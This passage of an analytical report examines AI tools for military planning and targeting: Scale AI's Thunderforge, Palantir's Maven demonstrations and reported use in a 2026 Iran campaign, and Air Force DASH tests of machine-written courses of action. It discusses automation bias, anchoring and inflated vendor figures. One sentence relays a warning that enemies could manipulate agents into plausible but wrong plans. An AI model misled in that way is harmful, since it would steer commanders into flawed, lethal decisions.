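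The table places each description in the planning process. These placements are interpretations of short public statements, most of which weren't written to address this question.

| Description | Step it fits | Who proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| Military requirements, 2024, in DefenseScoop | Mission analysis, COA analysis and comparison, plan development | Unclear |
| DIU, March 2025, in DevX | Mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis | Unclear |
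| DIU and Scale, March 2025, in Breaking Defense | COA analysis, plan development | Unclear |
| Stephenson, spring 2025, in Defense One | COA analysis | Unclear, but an option already exists |
| IEEE Spectrum on the agents, 2025, in beSpacific | COA analysis | People |
| Tadross, 2025, in beSpacific | COA development | Machine |
| White paper, January 2026, Scale AI | Mission analysis to COA comparison | Machine |
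| Overnight simulations, January 2026, Tadross and Jonker | COA analysis | Unclear |

These accounts are compatible, since a system made of many agents can both generate options and criticise a human plan. But Stephenson, who works for the command that was about to use Thunderforge, talks about assessing options, while the statements that clearly have the machine generate options first come from the company selling it. With so few statements, this difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that assessment was the part that worked first.

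### What a critic can and can't do for a plan

Suppose a command has to land 24 shiploads of supplies on an island. The staff plans to use the eastern port, which they believe can unload two ships a day, so the job would take 12 days. They give the plan to a critic, which finds that one of the two piers is too shallow for loaded ships. The port can therefore unload only one ship a day, and the job will take 24 days.

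This finding is useful, and the staff had made its own plan before receiving it. In response, the staff adds a floating pier, which raises the rate to one and a half ships a day and cuts the time to 16 days. The critic checks the new plan and finds nothing else wrong.

The island also has a western port that can unload one ship a day. Using both ports would have taken 12 days even without the floating pier, and a little under 10 with it. The critic worked properly, but the staff still ended up with a much slower plan than it could have had, because a critic tests the plan it is given and does not have to propose a different one. Criticism can improve a plan, but the staff needs another source of ideas if the best option is a different plan.

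A generator could have suggested using the western port. If one of its three options uses both ports, the staff gains an option it hadn't considered. But if all three use the eastern port and the planners see them before drafting anything, they may anchor on that port, as they might on the northern site in the river-crossing example.

Automation bias takes a different form in each role. Planners may accept an option from a generator that they should have rejected. If a critic reports no weaknesses, a tired staff may treat the plan as cleared, although the critic may have found none only because it lacked data, for example on water depth. A critic can also raise a false alarm and lead planners to drop a good plan.

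Experienced planners can also more easily challenge a machine that critiques their own plan. They know why the plan uses the eastern port, for example, and can say whether an objection misses the point. Someone reviewing an option the machine generated first has to work out the reasons for it. But people often defend plans they have written, so a staff might dismiss a sound objection that it would have accepted if the plan were someone else's.

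The distinction between generator and critic becomes less clear if the critic also suggests repairs. In the example, it might recommend the floating pier and then a different sequence of ships. After a dozen such changes, the machine will have written much of the plan. The staff would still have started with its own idea, but it might have trouble saying which parts of the final plan it had thought through. Keeping a copy of the original sketch would be an easy way to help with this.

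### Thousands of simulations

In its white paper, Scale explains how the testing should work. A planner asks a question in ordinary language. Agents turn the question into commands for a simulation, start it, collect the results and write a report. Other agents can then change some of the inputs and run the simulation again to explore different scenarios or courses of action. One of the first simulations Scale is connecting to Thunderforge is DARPA's SAFE-SiM, which models missions from the seafloor to space and runs faster than real time.

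Staffs now depend on specialist analysts to operate such models, which can take days to run and produce output that is hard to interpret. According to the white paper, modelling is therefore often the first part of the joint planning process that staffs abandon in a crisis. If ordinary planners could run the simulations, they might keep this step. This seems to be the strongest practical argument for Thunderforge, and it applies equally when people, rather than AI, write the options.

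Simulations also provide some protection against a language model's mistakes. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for DIU as a contractor, acknowledges in the IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by beSpacific that a model can present a convincing plan that sends a warship straight through Australia. A simulation with a map should catch that, as well as a ship running out of fuel. It is less likely to catch a bad guess about what the enemy will do, because someone has to put the enemy's behaviour into the simulation.

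A large number of runs can make this problem harder to see. Suppose a command simulates the supply plan 10,000 times and it succeeds in 90 percent of the runs. The random error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the figure looks very precise. But suppose the eastern port stays open in every run. If there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy closes it, and the plan then succeeds only one time in ten, the real chance of success is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10, or 66 percent. To correct the estimate, someone would have to consider that the port might close, because more runs with the port open would still give about 90 percent.

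Scale calls the full version of this idea a planning "multiverse". Agents would run thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations and give planners a structured set to choose from, so most of the narrowing would happen before a person saw any options. If the agents rank the variations by chance of success, an option that does badly under the shared assumption may never reach the planners, even if it would do best without that assumption. The two-port plan might be such an option. If splitting the ships between two ports stretches the escorts, the plan could be faster but less likely to succeed while the eastern port stays open, and much more likely to succeed if that port closes.

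The white paper acknowledges some of these dangers. It warns that an enemy could manipulate an agent into producing plausible but wrong courses of action that people then approve under time pressure, and that a convincing rationale can hide an error. It therefore calls for independent verification of what the systems do. A draft written separately by the staff would be one easy form of verification, though the white paper doesn't suggest it.

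### Scale's argument for being "on the loop"

Scale argues that war now moves too fast for the present staff system. In its view, people who examine everything themselves become a bottleneck, and an enemy with faster software could act several times before they respond. Scale therefore wants commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would supervise, set the intent, and intervene in decisions when necessary.

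This may change commanders' work less than it appears. The white paper describes being on the loop as having higher-level courses of action "presented for decision". Commanders already work that way when they approve a course of action, and few draw up the options themselves. Planners' work would change most, from writing options to reviewing them.

Tadross and Jonker also describe the alternative a bit unfairly. They say a commander in the loop manually reviews every data packet. That would be hard to defend, but planners can leave the data to software and still write the first option themselves.

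Some of Scale's best examples come from missile defence. Ships and air-defence batteries use systems such as Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx that can detect and engage an incoming missile faster than a human chain of command could respond. With only seconds to act, it makes sense for people to set the rules in advance and supervise. A theatre plan can take up to two years, so it doesn't have the same time pressure. A crisis is a harder case, and Tadross and Jonker say that in a war with China the United States might not have even two days. But an hour of independent drafting would take only about 2 percent of two days.

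Overnight simulation would make it easier still. If the agents work through the night, the staff can write down its own option in the evening and compare it with the results in the morning. This parallel order adds almost no time, but it requires that nobody see the machine's options before the staff has written its own.

Scale accepts that one rule won't suit every mission, and its white paper suggests more autonomy for actions that are urgent, tightly limited or mostly reversible. It says that individual targeting, urban operations and strategic actions that could escalate a war will probably need a direct human decision, even if that takes longer. Many of the plans at Indo-Pacific Command must involve a risk of escalation. But requiring a human decision doesn't settle who proposes the options, so a commander could still be choosing from a list that a machine wrote.

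### Pacific Sentry, 2025

Indo-Pacific Command first tried Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff and subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. The exercise also helps certify those subordinate commands as ready for combat. The first part took place in early April 2025. Stephenson said existing AI tools had already featured in one exercise and that the next phase would combine them with Thunderforge for modelling, simulation and assessing courses of action.

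The IEEE Spectrum article confirms that the command tested some of Thunderforge's AI capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June, which matches the timing of Pacific Sentry's second half. The article describes the project as still in its early stages.

The two accounts show that Thunderforge reached a real headquarters within about three months of the contract announcement, which is quick for the Pentagon, but they don't show whether it helped. Stephenson spoke before the second half began, and neither account reports how many planners used the tool, whether they had options of their own by then, or whether any plan changed because of it. It would also be hard to learn much about how the order of proposals matters from an exercise that wasn't designed to test it, because the staff went through the scenario once and no second staff did the same work without the tool.

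Stephenson called large language models a stepping stone. He wanted the command eventually to use AI to understand what was happening in a fight and how its own forces were doing. The software would then move from analyzing COAs to providing the information planners work from, so it could influence every option they write.

European Command has said less in public. MeriTalk reports that the command's chief of staff, General Peter Andrysiak, praised Thunderforge as part of the effort to digitise the command's decision-making. According to the white paper, testing was under way there as well as in the Pacific by January 2026.

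### The claim that teams were 36 percent faster

In autumn 2026, Scale AI was advertising an e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, with a promise to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 percent and a mention of real-world results from Thunderforge at both commands.

A narrower version appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which on 6 October summarized promotional material that Breaking Defense carried about the same book. It says that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. A third version, on Scale AI's website, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, has the oddly worded "mission and mission analysis". The website doesn't tie the figure to a product, and Scale also sells another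 planning platform, Donovan.

These are very different claims, because mission analysis is only one part of planning and ends before anyone drafts an option. In the earlier river-crossing example, the brigade headquarters spent 144 of its 480 planning minutes on mission analysis. Cutting mission analysis by 36 percent would save 52 minutes, or about 11 percent of the total, while cutting all planning by 36 percent would save 173 minutes. A theatre command divides its time differently, so the exact numbers won't apply, but the gap will be large wherever mission analysis is a modest part of the work.

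"36 percent faster" could mean that the time fell by 36 percent or that the teams worked at 1.36 times the normal speed. The second would cut the 144 minutes to 106, a saving of about 26 percent. The advertisement's wording suggests the first meaning, but the other versions of the claim could mean either.

The mention of control groups is encouraging because it suggests that someone compared teams with and without the software. But none of the three versions identifies the research organization, the number of teams, their task, or who judged the quality of their work. The 36 percent figure is an unverified vendor claim until the organization publishes a report under its own name.

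It is still plausible, because mission analysis involves a lot of reading and summarising, which language models do quickly. Quality is harder to judge, because a good average can hide a serious mistake. A summary could be clearer than anything a human team wrote and still leave out the one line that changes the problem, such as the loss of the engineers in Pitts's example.

Scale's own white paper includes a good example of a more useful result. In 2020, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested computer vision for guarding bases. The system spotted intruders at least as well as people did in bright daylight and full darkness, but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The centre therefore told users that they could halve the guards by day and at night, but should post as many as possible at dawn and dusk, and might even switch the system off then. A single average would have hidden this difference,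 and a planning staff would similarly want to know which kinds of mission, and which parts of mission analysis, produced the saving.

The figure concerns mission analysis, the step before COA development, so even if independent researchers confirmed it, it would be of little use in deciding whether Thunderforge should propose options first. A staff that used AI to finish mission analysis early could spend the saved time on its own options or go straight to the generator. The white paper recommends tests that could help, in which planning staffs with agents compete against staffs without them. To study the order of proposals, the Pentagon would need a third group that has the same agents but writes its own options before looking at the agents' options.

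### Where the programme stands

In January 2026, the white paper described Thunderforge as a prototype. Some of the more striking ideas in it, such as "living plans" that update themselves from live sensor data, were not yet capabilities. By October, the promotional material that Newsroom America summarises described the technology as deployed at both commands. Scale AI's *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* lists Thunderforge among the company's Pentagon projects and COA development among the uses for its agents.

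It isn't clear how much progress this represents. "Deployed" could mean that planners use Thunderforge to write real war plans, or that it is installed on the commands' networks for exercises and trials. DIU planned at the start to extend the system to the other combatant commands if it met expectations. An official decision to extend it would be better evidence of success than a change of wording in the company's marketing.

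### Staffs with agents at every step

Public descriptions of Thunderforge still mostly assume that a conventional staff will use it. In a July 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose redesigning the staff itself. The report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, is subtitled "Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff", after the system of specialised sections that armies have used for about 200 years.

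Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that such staffs are too slow and make easy targets. China plans to disrupt American command networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and a large central headquarters is hard to hide. Jensen and Strohmeyer want smaller staffs, in which AI agents combine intelligence reports, refine the threat assessment and recommend actions. They examine three designs (Networked, Relational and Adaptive) and conclude that the Adaptive staff is the most effective and resilient. They also say smaller, faster staffs generate better options more quickly than large ones.

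The report comes from people with a stake in its subject. Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare and strategy, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which worked on Thunderforge with Indo-Pacific Command, supported the report. That doesn't make its claims wrong, and the point that large headquarters are targets holds without any claim about AI. But a small headquarters could be safer and still write worse plans, so the claim about better options needs its own evidence.

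When agents work at every step, it is much harder to say where a generator sits. Even if the planners have not asked for an option, they will have read a threat assessment that agents wrote and seen a recommendation soon afterwards. To keep a human-first order, the staff would have to interrupt the process deliberately and hide the recommendation until the planners have written something down. A smaller staff would also produce less varied drafts. In the river-crossing example, five of the seven planners drafted while two ran the tool, but with a staff of three, only one or two could draft.

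The full text, which The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, recommends audit trails that show how agents reach their recommendations, so that commanders can check them. It also recommends using data from every major exercise to retrain the agents within weeks. The two ideas could work well together if the audit trails also record what planners thought before they saw a recommendation. Without that record, retraining could narrow the range of options over time, because if planners start from the agents' options in an exercise, agents retrained on the resulting plans will partly be learning from their own output.

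Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect people to take over if the networks fail. This is a good reason for planners to keep drafting their own options, even if the agents' options turn out to be better on average. Otherwise, staffs that have only reviewed a machine's plans would have to write their first plan during an attack.

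## Palantir's demonstrations of options sent from analyst to commander

Palantir, the American data company behind the US military's Maven Smart System, has published videos in which one analyst gets courses of action from a chatbot and passes them to a commander. Accounts of the best-known video don't mention a planning staff.

Wired described the demonstrations in a March 2026 article, which NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises. They show Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a military's own data. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks what unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures, then asks for courses of action. The chatbot offers an airstrike,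 long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst sends these options to a commander. Once the commander chooses, the software analyses the ground, plans routes for the troops and assigns jammers to disrupt enemy communications.

In April 2023, Palantir released a video of an operator using its AI software to plan an attack. The operator types requests such as "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment" and asks how many Javelin anti-tank missiles a unit called Team Omega has (AI News, 2023). According to Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, a drone finds a T-80 tank, and the software suggests attacking it with an F-16 jet, artillery or Javelins. The operator then has the software automatically send the three options up the chain of command.

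The date matters because NDTV's article is largely about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir began offering to defence agencies only in November 2024. The 2023 video showed small open models. If Wired was describing the same scenario, as seems very likely, the scenario is not evidence of how well Claude plans.

The 2023 video also does not show that any military was working this way. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls it an illustrative scenario of planned future capabilities. That same month, Palantir's chief technology officer told a Senate subcommittee that creative assistants for operational planning were among the future uses of language models (Sankar, 2023, *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*). The video is good evidence of how Palantir imagined dividing the work, but not of the quality of the options.

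### Which planning steps the sequence contains

The table sets the published accounts of the demonstration against the seven steps of the MDMP.

| MDMP step | What happens in the demonstration | What the accounts don't mention |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | An alert about enemy equipment | An order, or guidance from the commander |
| Mission analysis | A guess at the enemy unit, then drone images | A problem statement, or limits on what the force may do |
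| COA development | The chatbot's three options | An option written by a person |
| COA analysis | Some checks of ground and missile stocks, apparently after the options exist | The enemy's reaction |
| COA comparison | The commander receives three options | Evaluation criteria, or a staff recommendation |
| COA approval | The commander chooses | |
| Orders production | Routes, jammers and a summary of the plan | Coordination with neighbouring units |

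The most serious gap is in mission analysis. By asking in a single sentence for ways "to target" the equipment, the analyst has already decided that the force should attack it. The three options use very different weapons, but all of them are attacks. The equipment is 30 km from friendly troops, and a commander might prefer to move those troops or to keep watching until the enemy's headquarters appears. Neither alternative is likely to appear on a list of ways to strike.

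The lack of a wargame could also cause trouble. Suppose Team Omega has four Javelins. That may be enough for the one tank the drone saw, but the chatbot has guessed that an armoured battalion is nearby, which could mean 30 tanks or more. A staff that wargamed the ground option would soon ask how the other tanks would respond after the first was destroyed. AI News lists the operator's question about missile stocks only after the request for options.

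This is machine-first order, but planners don't later revise the machine's options or add their own. The question therefore becomes whether planners take part at all, rather than whether the tool comes before or after them. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* complains that the operator seems to do little more than agree. This may be a bit harsh, since a short advertisement would leave out long discussions. The commander can presumably reject all three options, but would then have no staff option to use instead.

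According to AI News, each of AIP's answers links to the records it is based on. These links would help an analyst check that the tank is there, but they wouldn't provide any options beyond the three already offered.

### Targets that won't wait for a staff

A good defence of the demonstration is that no staff would have run the full process for a fleeting target anyway. The Army has a separate technique for decisions during an operation. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* explains that speed often matters more than detail in this technique, and that much of the analysis may be done mentally. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a division commander who needs a plan now, but the next meeting on courses of action is three hours away and the written order is 14 hours away.

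In such a case, the chatbot's options should be compared with whatever one officer thinks of under pressure. An artillery officer may think of artillery first, so a list that includes an aircraft could be an improvement. The commander could also keep some independence with little effort by stating a first idea aloud before looking at the screen.

But officers use the rapid technique during execution, when they already have an order and someone has worked out the operation's purpose, its priorities and what the force must not hit. Similarly, the U.S. Army's *All According to Plan* describes crisis planning as turning an existing plan into orders once the conditions for carrying it out arise. A quick menu of options is much safer inside such a plan, because it builds on decisions that people had more time to make. The accounts of Palantir's video don't mention an existing plan.

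### What "course of action" means in Maven

The Maven Smart System is a widely used product, but its documented functions are narrower than those shown in the video. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone footage for objects of interest with AI. It now combines many sources of intelligence on one map and lets users act on what they see.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that he turned a detected object into a target with a few clicks, and the software then proposed courses of action. Stanley said the aim at that point was to identify the best asset for striking the target. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks such assets, and a screen where users compare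 them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

In Palantir's demonstrations, a course of action is a weapon matched to a target. Al-Monitor (2026) similarly writes of the best course of action for striking a specific target. Army planners use the same term for a plan that covers the whole mission. The public demonstrations don't show Maven writing brigade plans, though a reader could easily think it does after hearing that it "generates courses of action."

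Some evidence suggests a broader role. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. That help could mean the models draft whole options or only answer questions while people draft them.

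Maven also helps planners without proposing options. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that American commands worldwide were already using the system heavily to share and analyse planning data when NATO bought it in 2025.

Palantir's software can leave people with even less to do than in the 2023 video. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company in May 2026, that parts of it can run automatically until a person approves a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon. In that setup, the person approves a single proposal instead of choosing among several options. A Palantir executive told her that the military decides how far to automate, within the law.

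### Officials and the press on the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign called Operation Epic Fury. The most detailed official account of Maven's part in it is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. The statement doesn't mention AI-written courses of action.

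Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, but this assurance doesn't cover who proposes a strike. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't identify the AI systems his command used.

Press reports go further. The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One unnamed person says in the Post's report, as excerpted on the website skybrian-links, that Maven and Claude together turned weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations. Newser's *Pentagon Got Help From Claude in Iran* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had Claude run wargame-style simulations, which sounds like COA analysis.

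Based on these reports, AI probably had a substantial role in choosing targets, but it is much less clear who wrote the plans. "Battle planning" could mean anything from a list of targets to a whole campaign. Accounts of Claude's role also differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist as saying that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets but helps coordinate Maven's other parts. Both accounts could be roughly right if older software produced the target lists and officers consulted them through Claude.

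Some of the confusion comes from treating the demonstration as a record of the war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven generated courses of action for American strike units in Iran. His source is Stanley's talk at a Palantir conference, but the remarks he quotes describe what the software can do, not a particular operation. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video of the talk was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that people had watched it and wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

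Joshi's account of targeting, summarised by Defense One, involves many more people than Palantir's video shows. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. The plans directorate turns the result into a war plan, and the operations staff write the orders. Maven may speed up several of these stages without removing the people who could object.

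Those people can still miss things. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. A choice between an aircraft and a missile would have done little to prevent this kind of mistake, since both would have been aimed at the same building.

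### What changes in a larger operation

The demonstration's sequence handles one target at a time, which makes it unsuitable when the choices affect one another, as they do when strikes draw on the same ammunition. Suppose a command has 60 long-range missiles and finds 20 targets a day, and the missile ranks first for every target because it is fastest. A commander who sees only one menu at a time has no reason to object to any of these choices, but the missiles run out after three days. If aircraft could hit 15 of the 20 targets each day, using them for those targets would make the missiles last 12 days.

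The Pentagon seems to have had a version of this problem. Stanley said in September that the Iran war showed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

Units also depend on each other. In a river crossing, artillery has to suppress the enemy while engineers build the bridge, and the tanks have to arrive when the bridge is ready. Choosing the best asset for each job separately won't produce that timing. The U.S. Army's paper on division staffs calls the MDMP the staffs' primary means of keeping up with the complexity, tempo and detail of a large war. The enemy will also react over days or weeks, so somebody has to test the plan against more than the first reaction.

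A larger operation also needs a reason for striking each target, which a better ranking of aircraft wouldn't supply. Defense One reports that Joshi credited the Iran campaign with operational excellence but criticized it for lacking a causal mechanism linking its targets to the aims of the war.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI tools like Maven could still shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties while keeping quality and human judgment. It found that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which exists only at individual units, in slides and home-made spreadsheets. Without that data, a generator could easily recommend using artillery that has no shells.

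Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was working to add supply, readiness and simulation to Maven. These additions would help with ammunition and testing, whether people or software write the options. The Army's staff college plans to put Maven in its core curriculum, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026), so its instructors will soon have to decide whether students use the software before or after they start planning by hand.

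## The Air Force's DASH comparisons of human and machine options

In a series of tests called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has compared AI with military crews working by hand on tasks much like the weapon matching in Palantir's demonstrations. In each test, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools, and air battle managers try them in a simulated war.

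Air battle managers follow a fight on a screen and direct aircraft as it changes. When a target appears, for example, somebody has to decide within minutes which aircraft should attack it and with which weapon. This job is much narrower than staff planning. A brigade staff decides what the whole force should do and in what order, while a battle manager usually works within a plan that already covers this. The Air Force narrows the job further with its Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the three 2025 experiments covered one small part of that model.

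The narrow task makes testing easier and faster than it could be with brigade plans, because a crew can get through many problems in an hour and a judge can mark each answer as workable or not. But because the task is narrow, a good DASH score is weak evidence about a tool that writes brigade plans. Most of the published results come from the officers who run the programme and from press releases by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts it.

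### DASH-1, April 2025

The first experiment covered how to decide which actions are possible, allowed and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. The actions ranged from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, so the software did not start by assuming a strike. Four companies and one Air Force team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes how crews handled one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the work, said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

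If software has the same error rate as people but writes more options, it also writes more wrong ones, which somebody has to find. For example, if people write 10 options and two are wrong, software with the same error rate would write six wrong options out of 30.

The crews also always worked by hand first, so they had some practice by the time they got the software. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gain, but it could explain some of it. The Air Force could have checked for this by giving half the crews the software in the first phase.

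### DASH-2 and "400 times faster"

DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews work without help, then built tools that return a ranked list of weapon systems for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools.

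The best-known result is that AI wrote courses of action about 400 times faster than people did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) derives this figure from numbers that Major General Robert Claude gave at a conference. People wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, or 320 seconds each, while the software wrote 10 in roughly eight seconds, or 0.8 seconds each.

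The 400-fold figure compares options produced per second, but a crew would notice how long it waits for a set of options. That wait would be eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, or 120 times shorter. The remaining factor of about 3.3 comes from the software writing 10 options where people wrote three, which helps only if the extra seven are worth having.

Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's numbers, since 16 minutes divided by 16 is one minute, not eight seconds. Ohlund's figure may average several tools or include the time a person spends using the output. If it includes that time, it is more useful to a commander.

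The software was very fast by all of these measures, but COA-GPT also drafts in seconds, so speed is no longer surprising and the quality of the options matters more. Ohlund said one company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude was less upbeat and said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being matched to a target in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not see through the cloud.

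Mistakes like that are easy to fix in the software once someone notices them, but they are hard to spot because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look sensible together. The developers had only two weeks, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

### DASH-3 and the scores of 97 and 48 percent

The third experiment, in September 2025, was the closest to planning. The software had to produce a "battle COA", a sequence of actions that meets the commander's intent. For a bomber attack, this means choosing a route, adding refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and a way to suppress the enemy's air defences, and timing them all correctly. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators.

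In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Ohlund reports that 97 percent of the best machine's options were valid, compared with 48 percent of people's. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software needed less than a minute. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are cases where a model makes things up.

Ohlund then gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The experiment deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no electronic warfare experience. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they normally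 rely on.

People and software received the same background material, about 20 pages that included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered the material, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company that scored 97 percent had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

If people scored 48 percent largely because they couldn't keep 20 pages in their heads, a good search tool might have raised their score a lot without proposing any options. The published comparison leaves out this simpler remedy. It would be fairer to compare the software with a crew that had the same tidy data and a quick way to look up a jammer's range, and doing so would show how much of the gain came from having a machine write the options.

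The two percentages also compare the best machine with typical people. Picking the best performer after a test inflates its score. If all seven tools had a true validity of 70 percent and judges marked 30 options from each, the top tool would score about 81 percent on average by luck alone. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives a score for the other tools or for the best human crew.

A decent argument for using the best machine anyway is that the Air Force can buy it and copy it to every crew, which it can't do with its best battle manager. For that purpose, the winner should be tested on a second set of problems to see if it scores 97 percent again. Luck of this kind also seems too small to explain a 49-point gap. The best tool probably did beat these people at this task, and Ohlund's caveats are better reasons to doubt that it would beat experienced people at familiar work.

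The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so the people running the exercise announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97 percent figure may therefore be a poor guide to whether the software would account for cloud blocking a sensor.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

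### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined its three functions in an experiment called MASH, with an M for "multi". According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommends what to do about a target, another ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could do it, and a third adds the supporting aircraft and other help. Different companies can supply each tool, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passes data between them. Members of the Space Force took part as operators for the first time.

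Each tool has to be more reliable when the tools are chained. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. If the first tool recommends only attacks, the chain could also narrow the options early, as the analyst's request did in Palantir's demonstrations.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop in the summer that analysis was still under way, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). He gave no figures for validity.

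Another DASH followed in July. Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action for a mixed crew led by a Space Force member. The crew did baseline runs and runs with the companies' software, but the Air Force's announcement contains no speed or validity results. According to Henley, Ohlund wants the experiments to move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to staff planning but harder to score, because judges who disagree about the right answer can't simply mark an option valid or invalid.

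### What people think of after seeing the machine's options

Comparing human and machine output can show which is faster, produces more options and makes fewer mistakes. Those are most of what matters to a battle manager with several targets waiting. The comparison doesn't show whether people who see the machine's options still come up with different ones.

A crew working by hand might think of a fighter attack, a jammer and a missile from a ship. With the software, the same crew might see 10 versions of the fighter attack and choose a good one. They would finish sooner and their choice would be more likely to be valid, so they would do better on every published measure, even though they no longer considered the jammer or the missile. DASH-1 couldn't have detected this loss of options even with perfect records, because the crews worked by hand on one scenario and with the software on another,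 and nobody knows what they would have proposed for the second scenario without help.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. She was describing the machine-first order, and her comment doesn't show whether she would have started somewhere else on her own or whether that would have been better.

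Other participants thought the experiment had widened their choices. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop during DASH-2 that he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, when he needs to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He saw the software's purpose as suggesting things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". His habit is itself a kind of anchor, and someone who has never trained with satellites wouldn't come up with a good satellite option by thinking alone for an hour.

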